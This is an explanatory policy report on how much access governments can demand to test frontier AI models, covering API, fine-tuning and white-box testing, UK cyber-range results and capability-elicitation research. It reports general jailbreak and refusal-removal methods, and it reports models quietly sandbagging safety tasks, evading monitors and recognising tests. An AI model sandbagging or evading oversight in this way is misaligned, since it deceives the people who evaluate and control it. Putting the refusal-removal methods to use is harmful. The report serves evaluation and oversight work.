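# How much access governments can demand to test AI models: from API queries to a full copy of the weights

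## The kinds of access testers can be given

Governments test advanced AI models to find out whether they are dangerous, and the developer must first give them access. That access can range from sending the model questions over the internet and reading its answers to holding a complete copy of it.

A model of the kind behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them. To train the model, the developer passes enormous amounts of text and other data through it, and a program repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to improve the output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on suitable machines and alter it. For that reason, many leading developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell use of the model through an API, an interface that lets software send queries to a model running on someone else's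 machines. Other developers release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. It changes the weights and therefore the model's behaviour. One use is to train the model to refuse harmful requests. Developers also add filters that check the model's inputs and outputs. Because of these safeguards, a tester can learn little from a refusal about whether the model could have answered.

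The case for having the state do some of this testing is that developers have an interest in the result. The UK's AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that "we cannot rely solely on the companies developing these technologies" to assess the risks. The case for testing before release is partly that harm may start on the day of release, and that nobody can recall weights once they are public. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add a more practical reason ("frontier" is the industry's word for the most advanced models). Outsiders with only the public product run into its safeguards, which can hide what the model can do, and into usage limits, which may stop them from running enough trials for a statistically sound result.

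### How far into the model testers can reach

Black-box access means sending inputs to a model and reading its outputs, usually through an API. A tester might ask the model a thousand virology questions and score the answers, or have it try to break into a simulated company network.

Grey-box access adds some internal information. A language model writes its answer a fragment at a time, and before each fragment it computes a probability for every fragment that could come next. If a model has a 4% chance of giving a dangerous answer to some question, ten ordinary queries have about a 66% chance of missing it, but a tester who can read the probabilities may be able to estimate the risk directly. Grey-box access can also include unedited reasoning text. Many models write out their working before they answer, and the public often sees only a summary.

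Fine-tuning access lets testers train the model further without seeing the weights. They can send their examples to the developer, whose machines do the training, and then query the altered model.

White-box access lets testers read and alter a model's weights and its internal activity (the intermediate numbers it computes while turning a query into an answer).

People draw these lines in different places. Charnock and colleagues count unedited reasoning text as black-box access, along with a version of the model without trained refusals, since testers can query that version through an API like any other. They class ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box access, and fine-tuning towards a training objective of the tester's own design as white-box. Their usage is defensible, but an official who writes only "grey-box access" in a demand invites an argument about what it includes, so it is safer to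 list the functions.

Testers also need information about the model, which Charnock and colleagues sort into four groups: what went into the training data, how the company configures the model for use (its standing instructions and tools), what the company's own tests found, and what safeguards are in place. Companies can share each kind in more or less detail. For internal tests, a company might give only an assurance, as when OpenAI told METR, an independent testing organisation, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. At the other extreme, it could share the full reports and transcripts, from which a tester could see whether a low score reflected a weak model or a weak test.

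Some of what testers want to know is not written down. The engineers who built a model know which tools and instructions make it perform best, and which odd results they have seen but never followed up. A demand for documents alone will miss this, so access should also include interviews with staff, or at least a named engineer who answers questions.

### Whose machines hold the model

Access involves two separate choices. Depth is how far into the model testers can reach, and custody is whose machines hold the model during testing.

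| | Developer's machines hold the model | Government's machines hold the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Testers only send queries** | Black-box testing through an API | Weight transfer, used for black-box testing (for instance on a secret network that no outside API can reach) |
| **Testers read and alter the weights** | White-box testing on the developer's premises or through a remote interface; no copy leaves | Weight transfer, used for white-box testing |

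"White-box" describes the bottom row of the grid and "weight transfer" describes the right-hand column, so they overlap in only one cell. An official who demands "the weights" in order to study a model's internal activity is asking for something different from what the work requires, and much more burdensome for the developer. Charnock and colleagues note that testers can do white-box work on site, or through an API while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

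The separation is imperfect in both directions. If an interface lets testers download every weight, the developer has handed over a copy, so white-box testing on the developer's machines depends on limiting what can leave them, for example by using a locked-down environment, or enclave. Narrower access also leaks some information. Charnock and colleagues cite work in which researchers inferred details of a model's size and architecture from its output probabilities, and they warn that access to internal activity makes it easier to reconstruct parts of a model, possibly including the weights. In the top right-hand cell, the government has a usable copy but promises only to send it queries. Unless someone builds a technical barrier, that limit depends on government staff following the rule.

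### Two schemes for describing access

In October 2023, when GPT-4 was still new, Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, asked what access outside researchers needed for their work. Their guiding idea was "minimal sufficient access": give a researcher the least access that will do for the project. To find out what that was, they reviewed published papers, interviewed researchers, and sorted the kinds of access into five groups:

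- sampling, which runs from plain queries to output probabilities and control over how the model picks its words
- fine-tuning
- inspecting the model's internals
- modifying the internals
- "meta" access, meaning training data, snapshots from earlier in training, related models of other sizes, and facts about how the developer built the model

Bucknall and Trager found that sampling from a model, preferably one fine-tuned for the purpose, was enough for many evaluations at the time, though the researchers they interviewed thought testing would have to move beyond observed behaviour. Research into how models work internally often required both inspecting and modifying them. Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build a "research API" with output probabilities, fine-tuning and stable model versions that would not change or be withdrawn during a study.

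The findings are three years old and out of date, and they concerned access that researchers requested as a favour rather than access that a state demanded. The principle of matching each kind of access to a particular task has held up better. Its distinction between inspecting and modifying a model is still useful to anyone drafting a demand, because a tester who needs to look at a model's internals does not always need to change them.

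The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a set of commitments that developers can sign, calls for "appropriate" access for outside testers but does not define the term. In response, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels in January 2026, AL1 to AL3, which combine access to the model with information and time. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
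| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Queries; snapshots from training; a version without trained refusals; unedited reasoning; filters on or off | Standing instructions; topics included in and left out of the training data; safeguards and how well they perform; assertions about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, or new models of low risk |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the testers' own data; output probabilities; control over sampling; the filters' responses | Settings for tools and data connections; detailed account of the company's test methods | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
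| AL3 | Full view of internal activity, with the ability to change it; fine-tuning towards a custom objective; direct access to the filters | Breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts; rules on staff access | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or a release decision that hangs on the result |

AL1, the lowest level, is labelled "black-box access and minimal information", but it gives testers more than a paying customer gets, including a version of the model without refusals and four working weeks to test it. Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, including the UK's institute, had less than a week. AL3, the highest level, specifies how deeply testers can examine the model but not who holds the weights, so it does not require giving testers a copy.

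Charnock and colleagues think the access levels match the wording of the EU Code, but they concede that the Code is open to other readings and that they relied on public information about current practice. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers. AL3 was more speculative, since in January 2026 they knew of no case in which outside testers had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Each level covers several dimensions of access, and a developer need not offer the same level on every one. However, one kind of access will not always make up for another. A hidden trigger planted in a model can be very hard to find with queries alone, even for testers who have the whole training dataset, and extensive documentation is of little use to testers who have five days to read it. Charnock and colleagues leave to future work the question of when a tester needs a deeper level, although most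 disputes over a demand for access will depend on it.

### How a demand intrudes on the developer

Meeting a demand for access can expose trade secrets and users' data, raise the risk of theft, take up engineers' time, delay a release, and allow the model to be used for purposes unrelated to testing.

Almost every level of access puts trade secrets at risk. The training data and the methods for selecting it are among the things a competitor would most like to copy, and output probabilities can reveal parts of a model's design. Charnock and colleagues point out that testers who work for several developers may also take know-how from one to the next without meaning to. The weights can also be stolen, which would give the thief the model itself, and the risk grows with every additional machine that holds a copy. Test results are worth stealing too, since a record of which tricks defeated the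 filters shows how to defeat them again.

The demand on staff time is less dramatic but more certain. Someone has to build the interface, vet the testers, supervise the work and answer questions, and the people who can do this are often busy with the release. Testing also causes delay, and 20 business days is a long time in an industry that ships new models every few weeks. The delay is a problem for the government too, because the developer may keep changing the model during those weeks and end up selling a different version from the one the testers saw.

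A demand for access can easily cover users' data, which is not among the risks that Charnock and colleagues discuss. Records of misuse contain what users typed, and the examples a company used for fine-tuning may too. A demand for "all incident records" therefore includes the private conversations of people who have no say in it.

Testers could also misuse the model. Charnock and colleagues imagine a malicious tester who uses a version that doesn't refuse requests to help with a cyberattack. The worry is larger when the tester is a government, and it doesn't depend on a rogue employee. If a government obtains a model to test whether it can break into networks, and the model can, the government now has a tool for breaking into networks, which some of its agencies already do as part of their work.

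Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage the security and staffing problems with measures that other industries already use, such as confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire, logs of everything a tester does, and a single liaison officer. That seems right for leaks and workload, but these measures do much less to address the risk that a government changes its mind about what the model is for.

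### Testing by consent: the UK's AI Security Institute

Most government testing so far has been voluntary, both in Britain and in the United States, where it is done under agreements with developers. The best-known example is the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before and after launch. Founded in November 2023, it has more than 100 technical specialists. By April 2026 it had tested over 30 models, according to a parliamentary answer by Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. In October it was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When Narayan announced this, he also told Parliament that the government had spent the preceding weeks working with the developers and with Washington to "retain access" to models before release. The government would have had less need to do this if it had a legal right to that access.

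The institute cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in November in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). The same month, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report on the gaps in British AI law. It describes the institute as "not a regulator", warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, and lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten critical gaps.

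Ministers have gone back and forth on whether to fill that gap. In late July the institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents across 122 runs of its own cyber tests. In the debate that followed, Narayan defended the voluntary system but did not rule out a legal duty to test, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. In October the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), who criticizes the clause in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interprets it as a very broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and make them test their models, with sanctions for those who refuse. Even on that reading, the government could reach a developer only as a critical supplier to a customer such as an energy company that uses its model,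 so it would not have a right to examine each new model before release.

On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, opposed such a right. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, reports that he argued testing before release should not become a legal duty, because Britain might then lose access to the most advanced models. Officials have a similar but narrower fear that the institute would lose its current early access if a new regulator were created.

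The fear is reasonable for a country that gets its leading models from abroad, but the evidence for it is weak. Smith cites Centre for the Governance of AI research that found developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK, and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. Britain had no duty to test at the time, so the 7% figure cannot show how many more releases a duty would delay or withhold. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee, answers that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

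## Testing through an API: what it can and cannot establish

In the simplest black-box test, the tester sends the model a list of questions and marks the answers. This can show what a model knows about attacking computer networks, but a break-in takes many steps, and a model that knows each one may still fail to carry them out in sequence. Testers therefore also run the model as an agent. A program gives it a goal and some tools, such as a command line on a simulated computer. The model replies with a command, the program runs it and sends back the result, and the cycle repeats, often hundreds of times. Everything that passes between the program and the model can go through an API, so testers can watch a model attempt a whole attack without access to its weights.

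### How testers run a black-box test

Testers begin by choosing the tasks. For cyberattacks, the UK's AI Security Institute builds simulated networks called ranges. One of its earlier ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which the institute estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The institute planted an exploitable route in that network for models to find. A model that completes the range can follow such a route, but it may not be able to find one that nobody planted.

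The tools a model is given matter almost as much as the tasks. A model can take in only so much text at once, and the record of a long attack soon exceeds that limit. When the AI Security Institute ran long tests with Irregular, an AI security company, it added a tool that condensed the record so the model could keep track of its work. The institute concedes in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that it cannot say precisely how much of a result is due to the model and how much to the software around it.

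Testers then decide how many attempts to allow. A language model's output is partly random, so two attempts at the same task can end differently. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. At that rate, a tester who allowed only three attempts would see only failures about half the time.

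Each attempt also has a budget, which testers usually set in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Until late 2025 a larger budget rarely changed the result, because models got stuck early. The AI Security Institute and Irregular found that newer models could benefit from 10 to 50 times the usual budget. The models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the budget, so another gain as large as the one from 10 million to 50 million tokens would take 250 million. A run at the 50 million limit cost about $10 on average, which adds up over many tasks and repeated runs. The institute says that the pattern may not hold outside cyberattacks, and that results from METR suggest it fails for some software engineering tasks.

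Finally, testers choose how to score the results. They can count only complete attacks or give credit for each step, which shows progress that a pass-or-fail score would hide. They also need a rule for refusals, since a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. OpenAI counts refusals as successes in some of its own tests, so that the score is an upper bound on the model's ability.

### Why a success proves more than a failure

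When a model breaks into a network during a test, testers still have to read the record of the run to check whether it used an unintended shortcut or had seen the answer in its training data. If it did neither, there is little doubt that it can break into that network under those conditions.

A model that fails a task may lack the ability, but it may also have been unlucky, run out of tokens, struggled with poor tools, refused part of the work or held back. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that OpenAI found the model quietly underperforming on safety research tasks such as red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and that the company's own monitors mostly missed it. Repeating a task makes bad luck a less likely explanation, but does little to rule out that the model holds back every time, perhaps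 because it can tell that it is being tested.

An official can therefore use API testing to justify stopping a release much more easily than to justify letting one go ahead.

### The UK's test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

On 1 December 2026 the institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, which simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network follows many standard defensive practices, and this time the builders did not deliberately leave a way in.

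The institute tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards off.

| Model | Completed runs in which it solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models worked without human help. They formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its ranges before. OpenAI rates both models "Critical" for cyber capability, the top tier of its risk scale. One criterion for that tier is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. The institute believes its results support the rating.

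Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several conditions that limit what can be concluded from this. A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, so they began roughly where an attacker with a foothold would. No security team was watching, so the test cannot show whether the models would escape detection. The network was also smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search. The next version of the range will separately test attacks that start outside the network and attacks that start from a foothold.

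The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) shows that the models can find and carry out an attack that nobody had laid out for them. The test needed only queries and answers, not the weights, but it did need the safeguards off. The paper warns that its results do not reflect performance with safeguards engaged. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model past its refusals. A tester with an ordinary customer account would mostly have measured those refusals. For this question, switching off the safeguards was more useful than any deeper access to the model would have been. Whether a government can insist on having them switched off is a separate legal matter.

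The test could not find the upper limit of the model's ability, because solving a range every time doesn't show how much harder a network it could break into. The institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". The model's failures are also weak evidence of a limit, since the institute accepts that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

Irregular had assessed GPT-6 Astra in September. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but reported no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". This is compatible with the institute's finding, because the targets were different and the institute's models started with a foothold. But an official who had read Irregular's result as "cannot attack hardened networks" would have been poorly prepared by December.

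### What grey-box additions buy

A tester who can query a model without safeguards may still want things that a paying customer does not get. Some are information from inside the model, such as output probabilities and unedited reasoning text. Others are conditions of service, such as a fixed version, no rate limits and a promise not to log the tests. These conditions disclose nothing about the model, but without them a test result may not be worth having.

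Output probabilities can save many queries. Without them, a tester would need about 900 queries to establish that a model picks the correct option in a multiple-choice question 30% of the time, give or take three percentage points. Probabilities also help testers find a wording that gets past the model's refusals. Most small changes to a question still produce a refusal, but the probabilities may show that one change made a compliant opening slightly more likely, so the tester keeps it and tries another. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) lists this guided search among the methods that plain queries do not allow. Probabilities are less useful when a model writes out long reasoning first, because the probabilities for its final answer depend on the reasoning it happened to write, so they would add little to a test like Zero Energy.

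Unedited reasoning text helps to explain failures. It may show that the model had found the right weakness when it ran out of tokens, that it decided not to try, or that it suspected a test. OpenAI evidently thinks the text is worth reading, since it includes its own models' reasoning in its internal monitoring. But testers should not assume the text is accurate. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that the explanations language models give for their decisions tend not to match how they reached them, and reasoning text may have the same fault.

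A fixed version means that the developer does not change the model during the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer snapshot of the same model completed it in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Luck alone could explain this gap, since two sets of ten attempts by an unchanged model would differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time. But the newer snapshot also completed a second range that no earlier model had finished, which suggests a real improvement. If a developer swaps versions partway through a test, testers cannot tell whether a difference in results comes from luck or from improvement.

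Rate limits cap how much a customer can send in a given period. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days, from 10 to 13 November. The median solve took more than 15 hours, so 12 runs could not have fit into that time one after another, and several must have run at once. An account with ordinary limits might not have allowed that, in which case the institute would have had to report on fewer attempts.

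Logging is the hardest of these to settle. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers on those cases without fixing the underlying fault, so testers have good reason to keep their questions private. A government's questions may also draw on secret information about weapons. But the developer has an equally good reason to keep logs, because it is letting outsiders use a version of its model that will help with a cyberattack. One compromise is for the developer to record only who connected and how much they used, while the testers keep the full transcripts and hand them over if something goes wrong. Testers who connect through an API still have to trust the developer not to record more than that, since their questions arrive on its machines.

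### When black-box audits are enough

In early 2024, publicly known outside audits of leading models rarely went beyond plain queries and a little documentation. Casper and colleagues argued that such audits fall short in five ways. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician whose company audits algorithms by black-box methods, responded to each criticism in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog, mathbabe.

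| Casper and colleagues' objection | O'Neil's reply |
| --- | --- |
| A model has too many possible inputs to test, so auditors guess which ones matter and miss rare failures. | Her audits use all the historical data they can get, which shows how a system treated real people. |
| Auditors cannot study the parts of a system separately, such as a filter and the model behind it. | An audit should decide whether something is going wrong, not where. |
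| Results can mislead: a system may pass a discrimination test and still reason in a biased way. | The reasoning does not matter if the system consistently passes a good battery of tests. |
| Black-box methods for explaining a decision are unreliable. | Explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense, so auditors should test for harm. |
| The results offer little help in fixing the fault. | Repair is an engineer's job, and an auditor who does it has a conflict of interest. |

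The two sides have different systems in mind. O'Neil writes about software that has already made thousands of decisions about people. From the records of those decisions, an auditor can come close to determining whether a hiring program turns down older applicants more often than equally qualified younger ones, without seeing the program's internals. A general-purpose model that has not been released has no such records, and the people most likely to misuse it will also look for inputs that no ordinary user would type. On how a model will respond to such inputs, Casper and colleagues are right that no finite number of queries can guarantee a black-box system's behavior unless the auditor makes further assumptions.

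O'Neil's replies on explanation and repair apply well to government testing. An official deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release needs to know what it can do, and can leave the repairs to the developer. Her reply on explanation is weaker where the law gives people a right to an explanation of a decision about them. Her reply about separate parts applies less well to government testing. A thief who stole the weights could run the model without the developer's filter, so an official does need to know how the model behaves with the filter off. But the developer can provide an API that lets the official switch the filter off, so this need doesn't justify demanding the weights.

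O'Neil's position on misleading results depends on the word "consistently". Passing every test is good evidence if the system behaves the same way outside the tests, but much weaker evidence if the developer has trained the model on similar questions or the model can recognise a test.

Despite their title, Casper and colleagues also accept that some black-box methods are competitive when the target is a language model. Testers can develop an attack on an open-weight model, whose internals they can see, and then try it on a closed one. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way. The claim that black-box access is "insufficient" holds for findings of safety, but these attacks and the Zero Energy example make it look too strong for findings of danger.

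Developers have a stake in this dispute. Casper and colleagues quote a 2021 submission in which Google, lobbying on the draft EU AI Act, argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system than direct access to its source code, such as checking its inputs and outputs. An official hearing this argument should ask whether the test is meant to find a danger or to rule one out.

### How little API testing intrudes, and what it still exposes

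For a model already on sale, plain queries expose almost nothing that customers cannot see. The weights stay with the developer, nobody reads users' conversations, and the developer can close the account when the test ends, leaving the government without a working copy. The computing also costs little, about $2,000 for twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost. The developer's staff still have to prepare a version without safeguards and keep it stable during the test, which probably costs more than the computing.

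An unreleased model is more sensitive than a released one because its answers show what a product can do before competitors know about it. A large enough collection of answers is also useful for training a rival's model, and unedited reasoning text is even more useful.

The greatest security risk at this level comes from access to the version without safeguards. Anyone who steals a tester's login to it can use, until the account is closed, a system that broke into Zero Energy at a median cost of $168. The developer can reduce that risk by accepting connections only from the testers' own machines. But the transcripts remain after the account is closed, and they may contain working attacks that the model invented during the test.

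## Fine-tuning access: measuring what a model can be made to do

An API test measures how a model responds to prompts. Someone who holds the weights, or who can send training examples to the developer, can change the model before prompting it. Fine-tuning access lets testers do the same and measure what the changed model can do.

### How a fine-tuning test works

In supervised fine-tuning, testers write example prompts, each paired with the answer they want. A program calculates how likely the model is to produce those answers, then adjusts the weights to make them more likely. Each adjustment, usually based on a batch of examples, is called a step. Afterwards the testers repeat their original tests and compare the scores.

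With reinforcement learning, testers supply tasks and a way of grading attempts, but no answers. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a cycle in which the model makes several attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and an update makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored well. This suits tasks such as breaking into a network, where success is easy to recognise but a solution is hard to write out. But the model can't learn from a task if all its attempts score zero, because no attempt is better than the others.

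Testers can do either through a fine-tuning API, which runs the training on the developer's machines. Commercial services typically train a small add-on to the weights, according to *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for studying how fine-tuning affects safety. The testers choose the examples and perhaps a few settings, and have to trust the developer to handle the rest. Testers with access to the weights control the whole process, so they can choose which weights to change, define their own training objective and inspect what changed. An API is enough to learn how well the model performs after training on a given set of examples, as long as the developer does the training properly.

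### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. Because anyone could download and retrain them, testing whether the released version refused dangerous requests would have been a poor measure of the risk. OpenAI instead used its best reinforcement learning methods to make the larger model as dangerous as it could (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). It was simulating an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

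The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model could keep its scores on general tests. For biology, they also trained it to use a web browser and answer specialist questions. For cyberattacks, they trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

The biology scores rose substantially. On written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. It was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had rated below its "High" risk level. The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of the company's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity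 non-profit, the two models scored about the same on average.

The cyber training had little effect. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and no version solved any of the simulated networks without hints. The model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and abandoning promising approaches.

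Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gain to removing refusals and adding the browser. A tester given a browser and a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests might therefore have found much of the same danger through an ordinary API, without further training.

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the existing danger, and it kept the retrained weights private. Its estimate of the worst case could still be too low. The training sets were small, the tools were simple, and nobody tried adding back the hazardous biology documents the company had filtered out of the original training data. OpenAI was also judging its own product. Wallace and colleagues also warn against comparing a new model only with those already available, because a series of small advances could reach a dangerous level without any single release standing out.

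The scores are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI is withdrawing o3 from its API on 11 December 2026, according to its *Deprecations*, and its newer models have broken into Zero Energy unaided. The method is still relevant, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) includes a model's performance after hostile fine-tuning among the pre-release checks it recommends.

An attacker who only wants to remove refusals needs far less than a million dollars. Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes an April 2026 evaluation of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to a summary titled *Automated draft from LLL*, a tester spent less than $500 on computing and about ten hours to cut the model's refusals from 100% to 5% while keeping its core abilities.

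### Whether retraining predicts what prompting would find

Most people who misuse a closed model can only send it prompts. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) examines whether altering a model can reveal anything about that kind of misuse too.

They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, and applied eight methods meant to remove its knowledge of hazardous biology. They saved versions along the way and added one ready-made model, for a total of 65 models. They attacked each with five methods that change only the prompt and six that change the model itself, including fine-tuning. The table shows scores for the original and for three of the removal methods on a multiple-choice biology test, where guessing would earn 25%.

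| Model | Before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best attack that altered the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Knowledge removed by representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Knowledge removed by erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Knowledge removed by random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |

Che and colleagues tried fine-tuning all the weights and fine-tuning only a small add-on. The better of the two matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK's AI Security Institute then supplied a prompt attack that it had kept secret from most of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning needed no more than 16 steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight removal methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. One method resisted most of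 the fine-tuning attacks, but the resulting model often had trouble writing fluently.

Fine-tuning therefore usually gave a cautious estimate of what prompting could extract, though the estimate was sometimes far too high. After representation rerouting, the best prompt attack scored 28%, barely above guessing, while altering the model raised the score to 66%. An official who used the higher figure to predict what customers could extract would badly overstate the danger. Gentler changes, such as fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text, predicted the success of prompt attacks more reliably.

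Che and colleagues compare their approach to designing a building to hold several times its expected load. A safety margin is sensible, but results from one small model are weak evidence for how large it should be for today's leading systems.

### Recovering abilities a model does not show

A model that fails an API test may still have the ability being tested. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) studied this by hiding abilities in small models and then trying to recover them through training. A single good example was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one hidden subject often restored performance on others too.

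Greenblatt and colleagues found that reinforcement learning often brought out a model's hidden ability when they could grade answers but had no good examples to train on. It did poorly in mathematics, where the model's visible attempts were so bad that they rarely earned a reward. The researchers warned that fine-tuning may be unreliable if a model's hidden ability exceeds anything a human can demonstrate.

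In a harder test by the UK's AI Security Institute, one team prepared models for another to investigate. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) reports that training on one correct example of the test task restored full performance in every model that was deliberately underperforming. Some honest models also improved, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been holding back. Even with this training, the investigators classified only two of five models correctly. But if an official mainly needs to know what a model can do, recovering the ability matters more than explaining why it was missing.

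Taylor and colleagues found that training a model on tasks where it was already doing its best did not restore its performance on other tasks, and neither did training it to stop refusing. Testers may therefore need a correct answer to the same kind of dangerous question they are asking, to use as a training example.

A later paper, *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026), shows that reinforcement learning, the main method in OpenAI's gpt-oss test, can fail on models built to resist it. In a biology set-up modelled on OpenAI's, reinforcement learning failed to recover the models' suppressed abilities, and the score on one test fell. Supervised fine-tuning, however, worked quickly. In a coding experiment, the original model passed about 65% of the test cases and the resistant version about 20%, but roughly 100 steps of training on good answers from a smaller model restored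 the resistant version's full ability.

If a government can demand only reinforcement learning access, its tests could therefore produce a falsely reassuring result. Supervised training is not a complete solution either, because testers may not have full, correct examples for the dangers that concern them most, as Jang and colleagues accept. Researchers had also trained all these models to underperform, and Taylor and colleagues caution that it might be harder to restore the full abilities of a model that deliberately underperformed without such training. Jang and colleagues found that leading models can reason about underperforming during training when they know enough about their situation, but such reasoning is still some way short of underperforming successfully.

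In November 2026, supervised fine-tuning was still the most widely adopted way to recover a model's hidden abilities, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). Methods that work on a model's internal activity now compete with it. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) found that one of these methods matched fine-tuning across the eleven small and medium-sized models they tested.

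### Why a commercial fine-tuning service may not be enough

Commercial services often block the training that these tests require. On Microsoft's Azure service, a training job fails if its data contains harmful content above a set severity. If the data passes, Microsoft checks the fine-tuned model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. Such filters may also stop harmless work. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a customer complains that OpenAI rejected files that broke none of its rules.

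The models available for fine-tuning may also not be the ones an official needs to test. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists only the GPT-4.1 family, which is far behind the company's current models. OpenAI closed its self-service fine-tuning platform to new organisations in May 2026 and will stop accepting new training jobs from existing customers on 6 January 2027. An official who wants to fine-tune an unreleased OpenAI model will need a special arrangement with the filters turned off.

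Even then, the testers need good data. For biology, that may mean paying specialists to write correct answers to questions that few people should be able to answer. A fine-tuning API also requires the testers to send those answers to the developer, so a government with secret weapons knowledge may be unwilling to use one. Public tools such as *TamperBench* (2026), which combines existing attacks and tests for altered models in one framework, can help with the rest of the work. But testers still need the skill to tell a weak model from a training run that went wrong.

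A successful fine-tuning test can produce a more dangerous model than the one the developer started with. The testers may have removed the model's refusals and made it better at a harmful task, and the result is ready to use. The fine-tuning data is also dangerous, because anyone who steals it could try it on an open-weight model. The developer should therefore keep the altered model on isolated machines, limit who can query it, and delete it after an agreed period.

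### Which threats justify fine-tuning access

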